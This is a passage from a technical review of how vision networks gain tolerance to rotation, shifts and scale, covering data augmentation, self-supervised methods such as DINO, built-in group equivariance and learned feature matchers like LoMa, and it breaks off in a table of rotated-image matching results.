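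Bouyahia and colleagues tested a tighter version on a small convolutional network, using handwritten digits and pictures of clothing with increasingly strong rotations and shifts. The estimated limit, nearly all of which came from D, rose with the strength of the transformations and followed the measured gap. They report that moderate augmentation reduced memorisation, but in the caption of their plot they describe the information terms as relatively stable. The tests therefore support the predicted harm from strong augmentation better than the predicted benefit of moderate augmentation. They also concern only the gap, which can be small even when a network makes many errors on both sets.

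### Two views of one picture

Augmentation as described so far needs labels, but SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2020, works without them. It makes two altered views of every picture and uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for views of the same picture and dissimilar features for views of different pictures.

Suppose a batch has three pictures, so each view has one partner and four unrelated views. The similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.5 to each of the others. SimCLR divides each similarity by a constant, say 0.1, takes the exponential, and computes the partner's share of the total:

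e⁹ / (e⁹ + 4e⁵) = 0.93

Training pushes this share towards 1. A constant feature would make all the similarities equal, so the partner's share would be only 1/5. The unrelated pictures thus make the feature selective, as labels do in ordinary training.

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes DINO, a 2021 method that trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, on different views of the same picture. DINO doesn't need to compare these views with unrelated pictures. The teacher has the same design as the student, and its weights are a running average of the student's. To keep both networks from giving the same output for every picture, DINO subtracts the teacher's average output and exaggerates the differences that remain.

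The views are mostly crops. According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), the default is two large crops, each covering 32 to 100% of the picture's area, and eight small ones, each covering 5 to 32%. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student processes all ten, so the student may have to predict, for example, the teacher's description of most of a dog from a view of its ear. DINOv2 added a second task, in which the student predicts the features of hidden patches.

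DINOv3 followed in 2025. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that DINOv3's largest network has 6.7 billion parameters, up from 1.1 billion, and that its main new technique is Gram anchoring. Gram anchoring compares every patch of a picture with every other patch and keeps the similarities close to those from an earlier stage of training, when patch features were better. The crops have barely changed. *Growing to See* (2026) trains DINOv3 with two large and eight small crops in the same size ranges as the original.

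Methods of this kind also alter the colours. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists the standard changes as colour shifts, conversion to grey, blur, and solarisation, which inverts the bright pixels. Each change teaches the model to ignore some property of the image, so a list that works for chairs may not work for ripening fruit, where colour matters. The list doesn't include rotation, and this may help explain why DINOv2's features did so badly after a quarter turn in *What DINO saw*.

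### Measuring what a network has learned

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) measured the invariance of individual neurons. They set each neuron's threshold so that it fired for about 1% of random inputs, then counted how often it fired for transformed copies of the inputs it preferred. A neuron that fired for 40% of the copies scored 40/1 = 40. A neuron that always fires would score 100/100 = 1, so the measure does not reward constant features.

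According to *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026), Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) studied whole layers by learning a linear map from a layer's output for the original image to its output for the transformed one. If such a map exists, the layer is equivariant, and the features that the map leaves unchanged are invariant.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared how much a network's invariance depends on its architecture, on augmentation, and on the natural variation in the training pictures, which already show objects at many positions and sizes. The natural variation contributed most, and augmentation added to it. A convolutional network and a vision transformer were about equally invariant to shifts and changes of size, despite their different architectures.

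SEIS combines Lenc and Vedaldi's question with a method that needs no information about which transformation took place. It reduces a layer's outputs for the original and transformed images to their main spatial patterns. It then finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each set, that correlate as strongly as possible. If pair i has correlation ρᵢ and weights wᵢ and vᵢ, the two scores for r pairs are

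equivariance = (1/r) · Σ ρᵢ

invariance = (1/r) · Σ ρᵢ · |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of weights are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. A high equivariance score means that the spatial information survives the transformation in some form, and a high invariance score is meant to show that it has also stayed in place. This definition of equivariance is looser than one requiring a known rule for each transformation, since any linear relation counts.

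Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on small photographs in 100 categories and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and size changes of up to 10%. Equivariance fell from about 0.95 in the early layers to much lower values in the deep ones, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data.

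In a separate comparison, they trained the network with and without transformed copies of the same kind. Augmentation raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. The joint rise is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula for invariance multiplies each correlation by a number no larger than 1, so invariance can never exceed equivariance. But it does suggest that augmentation did not increase invariance simply by erasing spatial information.

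In a vision transformer, by contrast, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 at every depth, while equivariance rose from 0.44 to 0.59 and then fell to 0.47. The network could still classify well despite these low scores, because SEIS examines the grid of features before the network combines them into an answer.

The invariance score also has a weakness, because it compares weights on two separately computed sets of patterns. If every response shifted by the same distance with wrap-around, the patterns would shift too and the weights would match, so the layer would score 1 even though its responses had moved. In Lin and colleagues' own check, which used random shifts, turns and size changes, invariance did drop sharply, so the score seems to work better than this case implies. The trends are probably more reliable than the exact values.

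### Objects in unusual poses

All of these measurements used modest transformations. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested much larger ones in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 17 three-dimensional models, including a jeep, a park bench and a shark, at angles spanning a full rotation, and tested 38 networks on the images. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than on nearly upright views, with an average drop of 29.5 points. The networks did worst when the object was rotated by 90 degrees. At that angle, the most robust network mistook a tank for a shield.

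That network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had been trained on rotated pictures. It handled rotations of the whole picture very well, but it did less well when the object turned and the background stayed upright, even though the object's pixels had changed in exactly the same way. It had evidently learned to tolerate rotation of whole pictures better than rotation of objects alone.

Changing the size as well lowered accuracy further. Rotation about three axes combined with a change of size reduced it by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the chance of a correct answer under both changes matched the product of the chances under each change alone. A network that tolerates each change fairly well can therefore still fail often when they occur together. One that is right 80% of the time after a rotation and 70% after a change of size would be right 56% of the time after both.

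Real photographs were easier. On videos that people filmed while walking around household objects, average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary pictures, and four networks did nearly as well on both. Such videos seldom include unusual views, such as a chair seen from underneath.

### Vision-language models and rotated pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so researchers can ask them directly about rotation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a photograph was upright, upside down, or turned a quarter one way or the other. On a set of 50 photographs, GPT-5 correctly identified every upright picture and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those turned a quarter one way and 59% of those turned the other. People scored at least 97% on each orientation.

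This task requires equivariance, because the answer has to change with the picture. A model could fail it and still recognise everything in the scene. Niu and colleagues also improved accuracy with a method that resembles averaging over the group. They showed GPT-4o four further rotations of each picture, subtracted the added angle from each answer, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on the harder quarter turn rose from 21% to 86%, though the method required four calls to the model.

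Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, came closer to testing invariance. They showed six models two pictures and asked whether one was a rotated or resized copy of the other. Guessing would give 50%. The two strongest models scored:

| Question and pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy? Photographs | 99.5% | 92.7% |
| Rotated copy? Sketches of objects | 92.3% | 86.5% |
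| Rotated copy? Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Rotated copy? Handwritten English letters | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Same character at another size? 50 scripts | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Same character at another size? Handwritten English letters | 98.1% | 96.6% |

Most errors on rotated characters were missed matches. Gemini rejected 99% of the mismatched pairs from the 50 scripts but accepted only 55% of the true ones. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models recognise familiar things instead of comparing shapes. The size results fit this explanation, but the rotation results fit it less well, because both models did worse on English letters than on the mostly rarer scripts. All six models could also name the object in nearly every pair of photographs, but this is weak evidence of invariance because each pair included an unrotated picture.

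Two other tests found a similar gap between noticing a rotation and reasoning about it. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models had 84.2% accuracy at detecting that an object had turned. When they had to judge how the turn compared with 90 degrees, they scored 37.1%, where guessing gives 33.3% and people score 93.3%. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked five smaller models how a piece of text would read after a half-turn. None got more than 3% right, however the question was worded.

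### Whether more data closes the gap

Abbas and Deny's results partly support the explanation that these networks had not seen enough variety. Networks trained on about a million pictures did worst on unusual poses, those trained on the larger ImageNet collection did better, and the best had trained on 300 million or more. But the amount of data was not decisive, since Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, beat SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's augmentation included rotations and shears, while SWAG's used only crops and mirror images. A smaller version of Noisy Student trained on the same data did no better than networks trained on far fewer pictures, so the network also has to be large enough to benefit.

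In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and five vision networks choose between two names for each object. People were right for 98.9% of the rotated objects with unlimited viewing time, and for 69.8% when the picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds. The networks averaged 67.1%, and one of them, SWAG, reached 70.1%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, since nearly half the rotated pictures were chosen because another network had misidentified them. On the rest, the best of the five still reached only 82%.

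Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model, scored 97.7%, about the same as people. So current methods can produce near-human tolerance to unusual poses without built-in rotation symmetry. But vision-language training does not guarantee this tolerance, since GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have had different training data, or may have used the two names to reinterpret the picture, as a person can.

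More data is also the only one of these remedies that readily extends to solid objects. To show a network the underside of a jeep, someone has to photograph it or build a three-dimensional model.

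## Building rotation and scale into a network

Rotations in the image plane and changes of scale each form a group, so a designer can build tolerance to them into a network's layers, as convolution does for shifts, rather than relying on the network to learn it from examples. Much of the mathematics for this is older than the networks that use it.

### Steerable filters

An edge filter responds most strongly to edges in one direction. To measure edges in every direction, a program could rotate the filter a few degrees at a time and convolve the image with each copy. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, described how to compute the response at every angle from only a few convolutions.

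Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, works through the simplest case. The horizontal slope of the round Gaussian exp(−x² − y²) is the filter −2x · exp(−x² − y²), and the vertical slope is the same with y in front instead of x. Turning the first filter through an angle a leaves the round part alone and replaces the x in front with x cos a + y sin a. The turned filter is therefore cos a times the horizontal filter plus sin a times the vertical one. Since convolution only multiplies and adds, the same rule holds for the responses:

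response at angle a = cos a · (horizontal response) + sin a · (vertical response)

If the two responses at a pixel are 3 and 4, the response at 53 degrees is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and at 143 degrees it is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. The brightness therefore rises fastest at 53 degrees, and finding this direction takes only two convolutions.

Filters with sharper directional tuning need more convolutions to steer. Freeman gives the exact number, which depends on how the filter's weights vary around a circle. The slope filter varies as cos φ and needs two. A filter that varies as 0.25 cos 3φ + 0.75 cos φ needs four, because each frequency adds two. A filter that responds only to a narrow range of directions contains many frequencies, so steering it takes many convolutions.

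### Scattering

Handwriting varies in ways that no rotation or shift describes, because strokes bend and stretch. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, argue that a feature should change only a little when the image deforms a little. Full invariance to deformation would go too far, since a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7. Their condition is

size of the change in F ≤ C · (size of the image) · (steepest stretch in the deformation)

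where C is a constant. A uniform shift stretches nothing, so the right-hand side is zero and F has to be exactly invariant to shifts.

Fourier magnitudes are invariant to shifts, but a small stretch can change them greatly when the image contains fine detail. Suppose a picture has 100 fine stripes across its width. Stretching it by 1% leaves about 99 in view, so the peak moves from the 100th magnitude to the 99th, and the lists of magnitudes before and after hardly overlap. With 5 broad stripes, the same stretch reduces the count only to 4.95, and the list barely changes.

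Shifting the image to a standard position fails too. Bruna and Mallat prove that two images shifted this way differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between their Fourier magnitudes. This holds for any reference point, including the centre of gravity, which avoids the sudden jumps of other standard forms.

The scattering transform uses wavelets, which are short wave patterns of several sizes and directions. Because they are short, a small stretch hardly affects them.

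1. Convolve the image with each wavelet.
2. Take the absolute value of every response.
3. Average these values over a window, whose width sets how large a shift the feature tolerates.
4. Apply the wavelets again to the values from step 2, and repeat the process.

Step 2 is necessary because a wavelet's weights add up to zero, so its raw responses average to zero. The first-round averages are close to SIFT's pooled gradients and share their weakness. If step 2 gives 1 1 1 1 for one image and 2 0 2 0 for another, both average 1. The second round can separate them because the absolute differences between neighbours are 0 0 0 0 for the first image and 2 2 2 2 for the second, which average 0 and 2. Bruna and Mallat show two very different images whose first-round values are the same but whose second-round values differ.

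According to *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015), Mallat proved that scattering is invariant to shifts and stable under deformation. The filters are fixed, so only the classifier at the end needs training. In 2012, scattering achieved state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures.

### Group convolution, one quarter-turn at a time

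An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because a kernel that detects vertical edges misses them after the image is rotated. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) extended convolution from shifts to larger groups of transformations. The simplest case adds rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

Take a patch of 2 by 2 pixels that is white (1) on the right and black (0) on the left, and a kernel that adds the right-hand pixels and subtracts the left-hand ones. The response is 2. Turning the kernel anticlockwise by one, two and three quarter-turns gives 0, −2 and 0. If the patch itself now makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so that the white is on top, the four responses become 0, 2, 0, −2. This is the old list moved along by one place, as on the ring of four cells. A network can exploit this as follows:

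1. Convolve the picture with each kernel in all four orientations, which gives four maps per kernel.
2. Give each second-layer kernel four slices, one for each of these maps. To turn such a kernel, rotate every slice and move the slices along by one place. Apply it in all four orientations.
3. Continue in the same way through the later layers. Nonlinear steps that treat each value separately do not disturb the pattern.
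4. At the end, pool over the four orientations and over all positions, which makes the result invariant.

The last step depends on the task. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies the method to microscope images. It explains that a network for segmentation (labelling every part of a picture) should keep its output equivariant, so that the labels rotate with the tissue.

Cohen and Welling also explain why the network should not pool over orientations earlier. A layer that receives only invariant features cannot detect whether they are in the right arrangement. It could detect two strokes, for example, but not whether they are parallel or at right angles. RIFT lost information about arrangement in a similar way.

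The amount of extra computation depends on which ordinary layer is used for comparison. A layer that takes in and produces K sets of four maps does as many multiplications as an ordinary layer with 4K maps but has a quarter of the weights. Compared with an ordinary layer that has the same number of weights, it does four times as many multiplications, or eight times if the symmetry group also includes mirror images. Cohen and Welling call the extra computation negligible, which fits the first comparison. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) cites an ImageNet test that matched the number of weights, in which rotation-invariant networks were usually more accurate but took far longer to train.

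On handwritten digits turned to random angles, Cohen and Welling reached an error of 2.28%, the best result at the time. The quarter-turns cover only part of that task, so the network had to learn the angles in between from examples. They also tested CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a group of quarter-turns and mirror images. Lengyel and van Gemert (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions*, later repeated this test and could not reproduce the original errors for either network:

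| Network with about 2.6 million weights | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, as first reported | 9.45% | 5.61% |
| Equivariant, as first reported | 6.46% | 4.94% |
| Ordinary, repeated | 13.10% | 7.66% |
| Equivariant, repeated | 8.06% | 5.78% |

The equivariant network did better in every comparison, but augmentation with mirror images and small shifts removed more than half of its advantage. Any advantage on CIFAR-10 is a little surprising, because the dataset has no rotation symmetry, as *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019) notes. The network probably benefits because edges and textures occur at every angle even in upright photographs.

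Changes of size fit this scheme less well than quarter-turns, which map the pixel grid onto itself and return an image to its starting position after four turns. Repeated enlargement never returns an image to its original size, so a network can cover only a limited range of sizes. The network also has to interpolate between pixels, because enlargement doesn't map the grid onto itself.

### Learning the standard form

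Group convolution processes every orientation and pools at the end, so it is a form of averaging. A network can instead learn to put the picture into a standard form first. Cohen and Welling place both SIFT and the spatial transformer, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015, in this second category.

In a spatial transformer, a small network computes six numbers from the picture. They define a shift, rotation, change of size and stretch, like the six unknowns in Lowe's equations for locating an object. The program uses them to resample the picture and passes the result to the main network. Because resampling blends neighbouring pixels, the result changes gradually with the six numbers. Backpropagation can therefore train both networks together from the classification error, without labels for the correct pose.

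However, the six numbers may not change by the right amount when the picture turns. If the picture turns by 40 degrees and the estimate changes by only 30, the main network receives a picture that is 10 degrees off. Learned canonicalization, which Kaba and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by making the small network equivariant. For example, it could produce four scores, one for each quarter-turn, that shift by one place when the picture turns by 90 degrees. The program undoes the turn with the highest score, so the main network receives the same picture whichever of the four ways it was turned. The main network can be an ordinary pretrained one.

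Near-ties between scores still cause jumps. Dym and colleagues proved that no continuous standard form exists for labelled points under rotation. In such cases, training can at best make the ties fall on pictures that rarely occur.

### When only part of the picture changes size

A dog that walks towards the camera grows in the image while the background stays the same size. Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, designed a learned standard form for this case. Such changes do not form a group, because a growing object may hide another one, and no transformation can undo that. Rahman and colleagues therefore approximate them with stretches that keep the points in order. For example, moving the midpoint of a row from 0.5 to 0.7 enlarges the left half by a factor of 1.4 and shrinks the right half to 0.6 of its width. Another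 stretch can always undo this one, so these stretches form a group.

Their module estimates the stretch, undoes it, estimates what remains, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Pitts and McCulloch had proposed the same kind of loop for moving the eye. The module differs mainly in that it works on the features at several layers of a network instead of on the picture.

Rahman and colleagues compared the module with augmentation on two sets of images. Each image in the first set showed three handwritten digits side by side, each resized separately by a factor between 0.4 and 2, and the network had to identify the three-digit number. With 6,000 training images, all six networks they tried were more accurate with the module than with augmentation, by 2.1 to 5.6 percentage points.

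For the second set, they cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the background, and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its size. The module's advantage over augmentation was only 0.2 to 0.4 points in four networks. One of them, Swin, gained almost nothing from augmentation, scoring 77.94% without it and 77.96% with it. These networks had probably already learned from ordinary photographs to tolerate such changes in size.

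A simpler standard form, which chose among 64 ways of stretching the picture itself, did better than augmentation on the digits but 1.3 to 4.3 points worse on the photographs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the worse results to the distortion of the input.

### Augmentation against built-in symmetry, outside vision

Some of the most careful comparisons use data other than images. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated rigid objects that fall and collide, and trained transformers to predict the objects' next positions. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. One transformer had this symmetry built in and the other did not.

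With the same amount of computation but less data, the equivariant transformer's advantage grew. But when training passed over a small dataset thousands of times, augmenting it with new rotations each time, the ordinary transformer needed no more data than the equivariant one. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation had no effect, and the equivariant transformer was still better.

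Brehmer and colleagues also varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every budget. Their fitted curves for the lowest error L with C operations are

ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

According to these formulas, the ratio between the errors falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 over the range tested, but the exponents are too uncertain to establish that the advantage shrinks. C is only a theoretical count of operations. In practice, two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, and the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues also mention well-known models of protein folding and molecular shape whose designers saw no benefit from equivariance and used augmentation instead.

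Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, used a much smaller problem, with points in a plane and networks of 1,185 weights. The correct label alternates around a circle so that it stays the same after a turn of 1/n of a circle. The equivariant model averages its network's outputs over all n turned copies of a point. Adly measured how many training points each method needed before at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy:

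| Turns that leave the label unchanged | Equivariant | Augmentation in training only | Augmentation, with averaging in use as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | Not reached with 6,400 | 50 |
| 12 | 1,600 | Not reached with 6,400 | 1,600 |

The third column is weaker evidence against augmentation than it appears. In training, Adly's augmented network averaged its outputs over all the copies before computing the error, so training did not require its output for any single copy to be correct. Ordinary augmentation, which the experiment did not test, computes the error for each copy separately. As Adly points out, the fourth column matches the equivariant model exactly because the two are the same computation. They would not be the same for Cohen and Welling's networks, which keep track of orientation in their inner layers.

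Adly also tried averaging over the same number of turns at the wrong angles. This clearly did worse than averaging at the right ones. It seemed to do worse than no averaging at all, but that difference was within the margin of error.

In *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that generate molecules on a three-dimensional grid, a convolutional one trained on rotated copies and an equivariant one. The convolutional network's molecules were more often stable (72% against 41%) but less often distinct (57% against 95%). It also had 111 million weights against the equivariant network's 0.5 million, because a larger equivariant network would have taken too long to train. When Nowara and colleagues reduced the convolutional network to 7 million weights, 53% of its molecules were stable and 90% were distinct, much closer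 to the equivariant network's results, so size may explain a good part of the difference.

The convolutional network learned to reconstruct noisy molecules consistently at any angle, even when trained on 1% of the data. But its internal features for a molecule and its rotated copy remained quite different. It seems to have learned the same task separately for different orientations, which may be why it needs so many weights.

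### Built-in symmetry on ImageNet

For a long time, the extra computation discouraged people from building symmetry into large image networks. Bökman and colleagues found a way to save computation by building in mirror symmetry. They divide a network's features into two halves, those that stay the same when the picture is flipped and those that only change sign. For a row of two pixels, the sum stays the same and the difference changes sign. A linear layer cannot mix the two kinds without breaking this rule, so the weights between them must be zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two blocks of 500 by 500 weights, or 500,000 in total instead of a million.

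In this form, a large vision transformer called ViT-H scored 84.4% on ImageNet with about half the operations of the ordinary version, which scored 84.6%. Smaller networks lost more accuracy. A small version of ConvNeXt fell from 79.7% to 76.8%, and one small transformer failed to train. Bökman and colleagues used training settings that others had tuned for the ordinary networks, which may have put theirs at a disadvantage.

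Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, extended the method to quarter-turns combined with mirror images, a group of eight. Features now fall into more kinds that cannot mix, and a layer needs 5.33 times fewer multiplications. They made the first half of the network equivariant and tried two versions of the rest. One passes on only invariant features. The other, a hybrid, passes on everything, so that its later layers can use the picture's orientation. For ViT-H the results were:

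| Version | Operations per picture (billions) | Pictures per second | Accuracy | Change in accuracy on rotated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 167.8 | 569 | 84.6% | −12.6 points |
| Invariant | 104.0 | 657 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| Hybrid | 102.3 | 660 | 85.0% | −13.4 points |

Both new versions matched the ordinary network with about 40% fewer operations, but ran only about 16% faster. The hybrid did slightly better on upright pictures. Nordström and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs are normally upright and the later layers can use this. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar effect with SIFT patches.

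The same pattern appeared when the networks learned without labels, using DINOv2's method, and their features were then used for segmentation. On one set of everyday scenes, the ordinary features scored 34.7, the invariant ones 33.9 and the hybrid ones 35.1. For white blood cells, which have no upright position, a smaller invariant network beat the ordinary one on most measures.

None of the networks in the table had trained on rotated pictures, so the last column does not compare built-in symmetry with augmentation. Nowara and colleagues cite two image studies that do. Quiroga and colleagues (2020) found no advantage for equivariant networks in classification. Gerken and colleagues (2022) found a large one in the segmentation of images on a sphere, where augmentation improved with bigger networks and more data but still did worse. They argue that segmentation is the harder test because the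 network has to move a whole map of labels correctly with every rotation, while a classifier only has to keep one label the same.

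## Learned local features, and why SIFT is still in use

SIFT matches photographs in separate steps, so researchers could replace one step with a neural network and keep the rest. They started with the descriptor, then replaced orientation assignment, the detector and the matching. As they did so, less of the invariance came from putting patches into a standard form, and more from training data and comparing the two images.

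### Learned descriptors

Brown, Hua and Winder (2010) kept the hand-designed structure of a descriptor but used training pairs to set its parameters. The survey *Deep learning reforms image matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists linear discriminant analysis among the tools Brown, Hua and Winder used. This method finds combinations of measurements that differ little between views of the same point and a lot between different points.

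HardNet (2017) learned the whole descriptor. It is a small convolutional network that turns a patch of 32 by 32 pixels into 128 numbers, as many as SIFT has, so it can replace SIFT's descriptor in an existing program. For each matching pair in a training batch, the program finds the most similar patch that does not match, and computes the error

max(0, 1 + distance to the matching patch − distance to the closest wrong patch)

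If the right patch is at a distance of 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.7, the error is 0.8. The error reaches zero when the wrong patch is at least 1 further away than the right one. Lowe's ratio test also compares the closest match with the second-closest, but only after the descriptor is fixed.

A separate detector still chooses each patch's position and size, and usually its orientation. HardNet therefore receives patches already normalized for these properties and learns from data to tolerate other changes.

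### Learned orientation, and pipelines without it

LIFT (2016) replaced SIFT's three main steps with networks but kept their order. One network finds keypoints, a second estimates an angle for each patch, and a third describes the patch after it is rotated by that angle. Patches have no correct angle to train on, so the second network learns to choose angles that make the descriptors of matching patches similar. LIFT therefore learns the standard orientation for each patch, much as a spatial transformer learns a standard form for its input.

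SuperPoint (2018) dropped the standard form and uses a single network that processes the whole picture and gives keypoints with 256 numbers each, but no size or orientation. Its detector first learns from computer-generated drawings of lines, triangles and ellipses, where the position of every corner is known. The training program then runs the detector on many warped copies of each real photograph, undoes the warps, averages the results and uses the strongest points as labels for further training. This averaging happens only while preparing the training data, so a new photograph needs a single pass. SuperPoint's tolerance to rotation and changes of size comes from the warped examples, so it may fail on larger changes than these contain.

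### Steerers

A rotation-invariant descriptor discards a patch's orientation. In *Steerers* (2024), Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues instead model how a learned descriptor changes when the image rotates. If y is a keypoint's descriptor and the image is rotated by a quarter-turn, the new descriptor should be close to Sy, where the matrix S, called a steerer, is the same for every keypoint. The responses of Freeman and Adelson's hand-designed steerable filters follow a similar rule.

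Suppose a descriptor has four numbers and S moves each one along by one place, as a quarter-turn does to the responses in a group convolution. A keypoint with descriptor (2, 0, −2, 0) in one photograph then has descriptor (0, 2, 0, −2) in a photograph turned by 90 degrees. The squared distance between the two descriptors is 16, but it is zero after S is applied once to the first. A program that does not know the angle can apply S zero, one, two and three times and keep the best match. This takes only a few multiplications, because the network does not have to process the picture again.

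The descriptor is thus equivariant, and comparing the two images reveals the rotation between them. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Handles Orientation?* that the simplest steerer is the identity matrix, and a descriptor with this steerer is invariant.

### Matchers that use both images

SIFT's matching considers each descriptor separately. SuperGlue (2020) and its faster successor LightGlue (2023) take all the keypoints of both images together. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026), in *LoMa*, describe a matcher of this kind:

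1. Each keypoint's descriptor takes in information from the other keypoints in its own image, depending on their relative positions.
2. It then takes in information from all the keypoints in the other image. The network has nine rounds of these two steps.
3. The program compares the updated descriptors. If keypoint A gives 90% of its total weight to B, and B gives 80% of its weight to A, the pair scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
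4. It accepts a pair if each keypoint is the other's best match and the score is at least 0.1.

A learned matcher can use a nearby door or sign to tell identical windows apart, whereas the ratio test tends to reject their matches. The matcher learns from training data how to compare the two images, and its invariance comes from that comparison. Using relative positions makes its first step invariant to shifts but not to rotation, because the offset between two keypoints rotates with the image.

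The matcher also has to run on every pair of images, while the detector and descriptor run only once on each image. A collection of 1,000 photographs has 499,500 pairs.

### From images straight to geometry

Some networks compute the three-dimensional scene directly from images. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (Chui, Andrade-Loarca and Cremers, 2026) describes two of them. MASt3R takes two images and outputs each pixel's position in space, along with features for matching, but it needs a separate alignment step to combine more than two images. VGGT, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, computes the cameras and the scene from dozens of images in one pass. Both networks rely on training data and on comparing the images with each other, and neither needs to put patches into a standard form.

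### The comparisons of 2017

*HPatches* (Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark of 116 short photo sequences in which either the viewpoint on a flat surface or the lighting changes. The paper found that simple normalisation brought hand-crafted descriptors up to the level of the learned ones of the time. That year, Schönberger and colleagues tested descriptors by using them to reconstruct scenes in 3D. The best hand-crafted ones, including DSP-SIFT, did as well as the learned ones or better.

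These results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that both studies tested early learned descriptors, mostly on hand-crafted keypoints, before learned matchers existed. They conclude that the classical steps remain practical but often fail under extreme lighting, large viewpoint changes, weak texture, repeated patterns or occlusion.

### LoMa and harder benchmarks

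Most matching benchmarks take their pictures from successful reconstructions, so an existing program has already matched them. Nordström and colleagues therefore collected HardMatch, a set of 1,000 difficult image pairs with points matched by hand. It includes photographs taken a century apart, night and day views, and drawings paired with photographs. They looked for pairs on which the network RoMa v2 was uncertain, which may put that network at a disadvantage.

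Their own system, LoMa, combines an existing detector and descriptor with a matcher based on LightGlue. They trained the descriptor and the matcher on 17 datasets. In the table, the first two columns score the estimated camera positions, giving 100 for no error and 0 for errors above 20 degrees. The third measures how well the estimated geometry fits the hand-labelled points. The last gives the percentage of night photographs that the system located to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, using a map built from daytime photographs.

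| Method | Outdoor (MegaDepth) | Indoor (ScanNet) | HardMatch | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint + LightGlue | 76.4 | 48.9 | 34.8 | 43.4 |
| ALIKED + LightGlue | 79.3 | 43.5 | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| LoMa's descriptor, matched by similarity alone | 80.9 | 55.6 | 39.5 | – |
| LoMa-B | 83.6 | 68.2 | 51.1 | 54.7 |
| MASt3R | 76.9 | 74.1 | 33.6 | – |
| VGGT | 70.0 | 73.4 | 28.4 | – |

ALIKED is a learned detector and descriptor from 2023, and LoMa-B is one of the smaller LoMa models. Adding the learned matcher to LoMa's descriptor raised the indoor score by nearly 13 points but the outdoor score by less than 3. MASt3R and VGGT did best indoors and worst on HardMatch.

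More varied training data brought the largest improvement, adding 9.1 points on the validation pairs of HardMatch, compared with 5.7 for the new detector and descriptor and 1.4 for a larger matcher. These tests did not include SIFT, so they do not measure how far it is behind learned methods.

### Turning the pictures

In *Who Handles Orientation?*, Nordström and colleagues turned each picture of a pair by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. They tested three versions of LoMa, which differed in whether training had included rotated pictures:

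| Method | Outdoor, upright | Outdoor, rotated | Indoor, upright | Indoor, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint + LightGlue | 76.4 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 12.3 |
| ALIKED + LightGlue | 79.3 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 10.6 |
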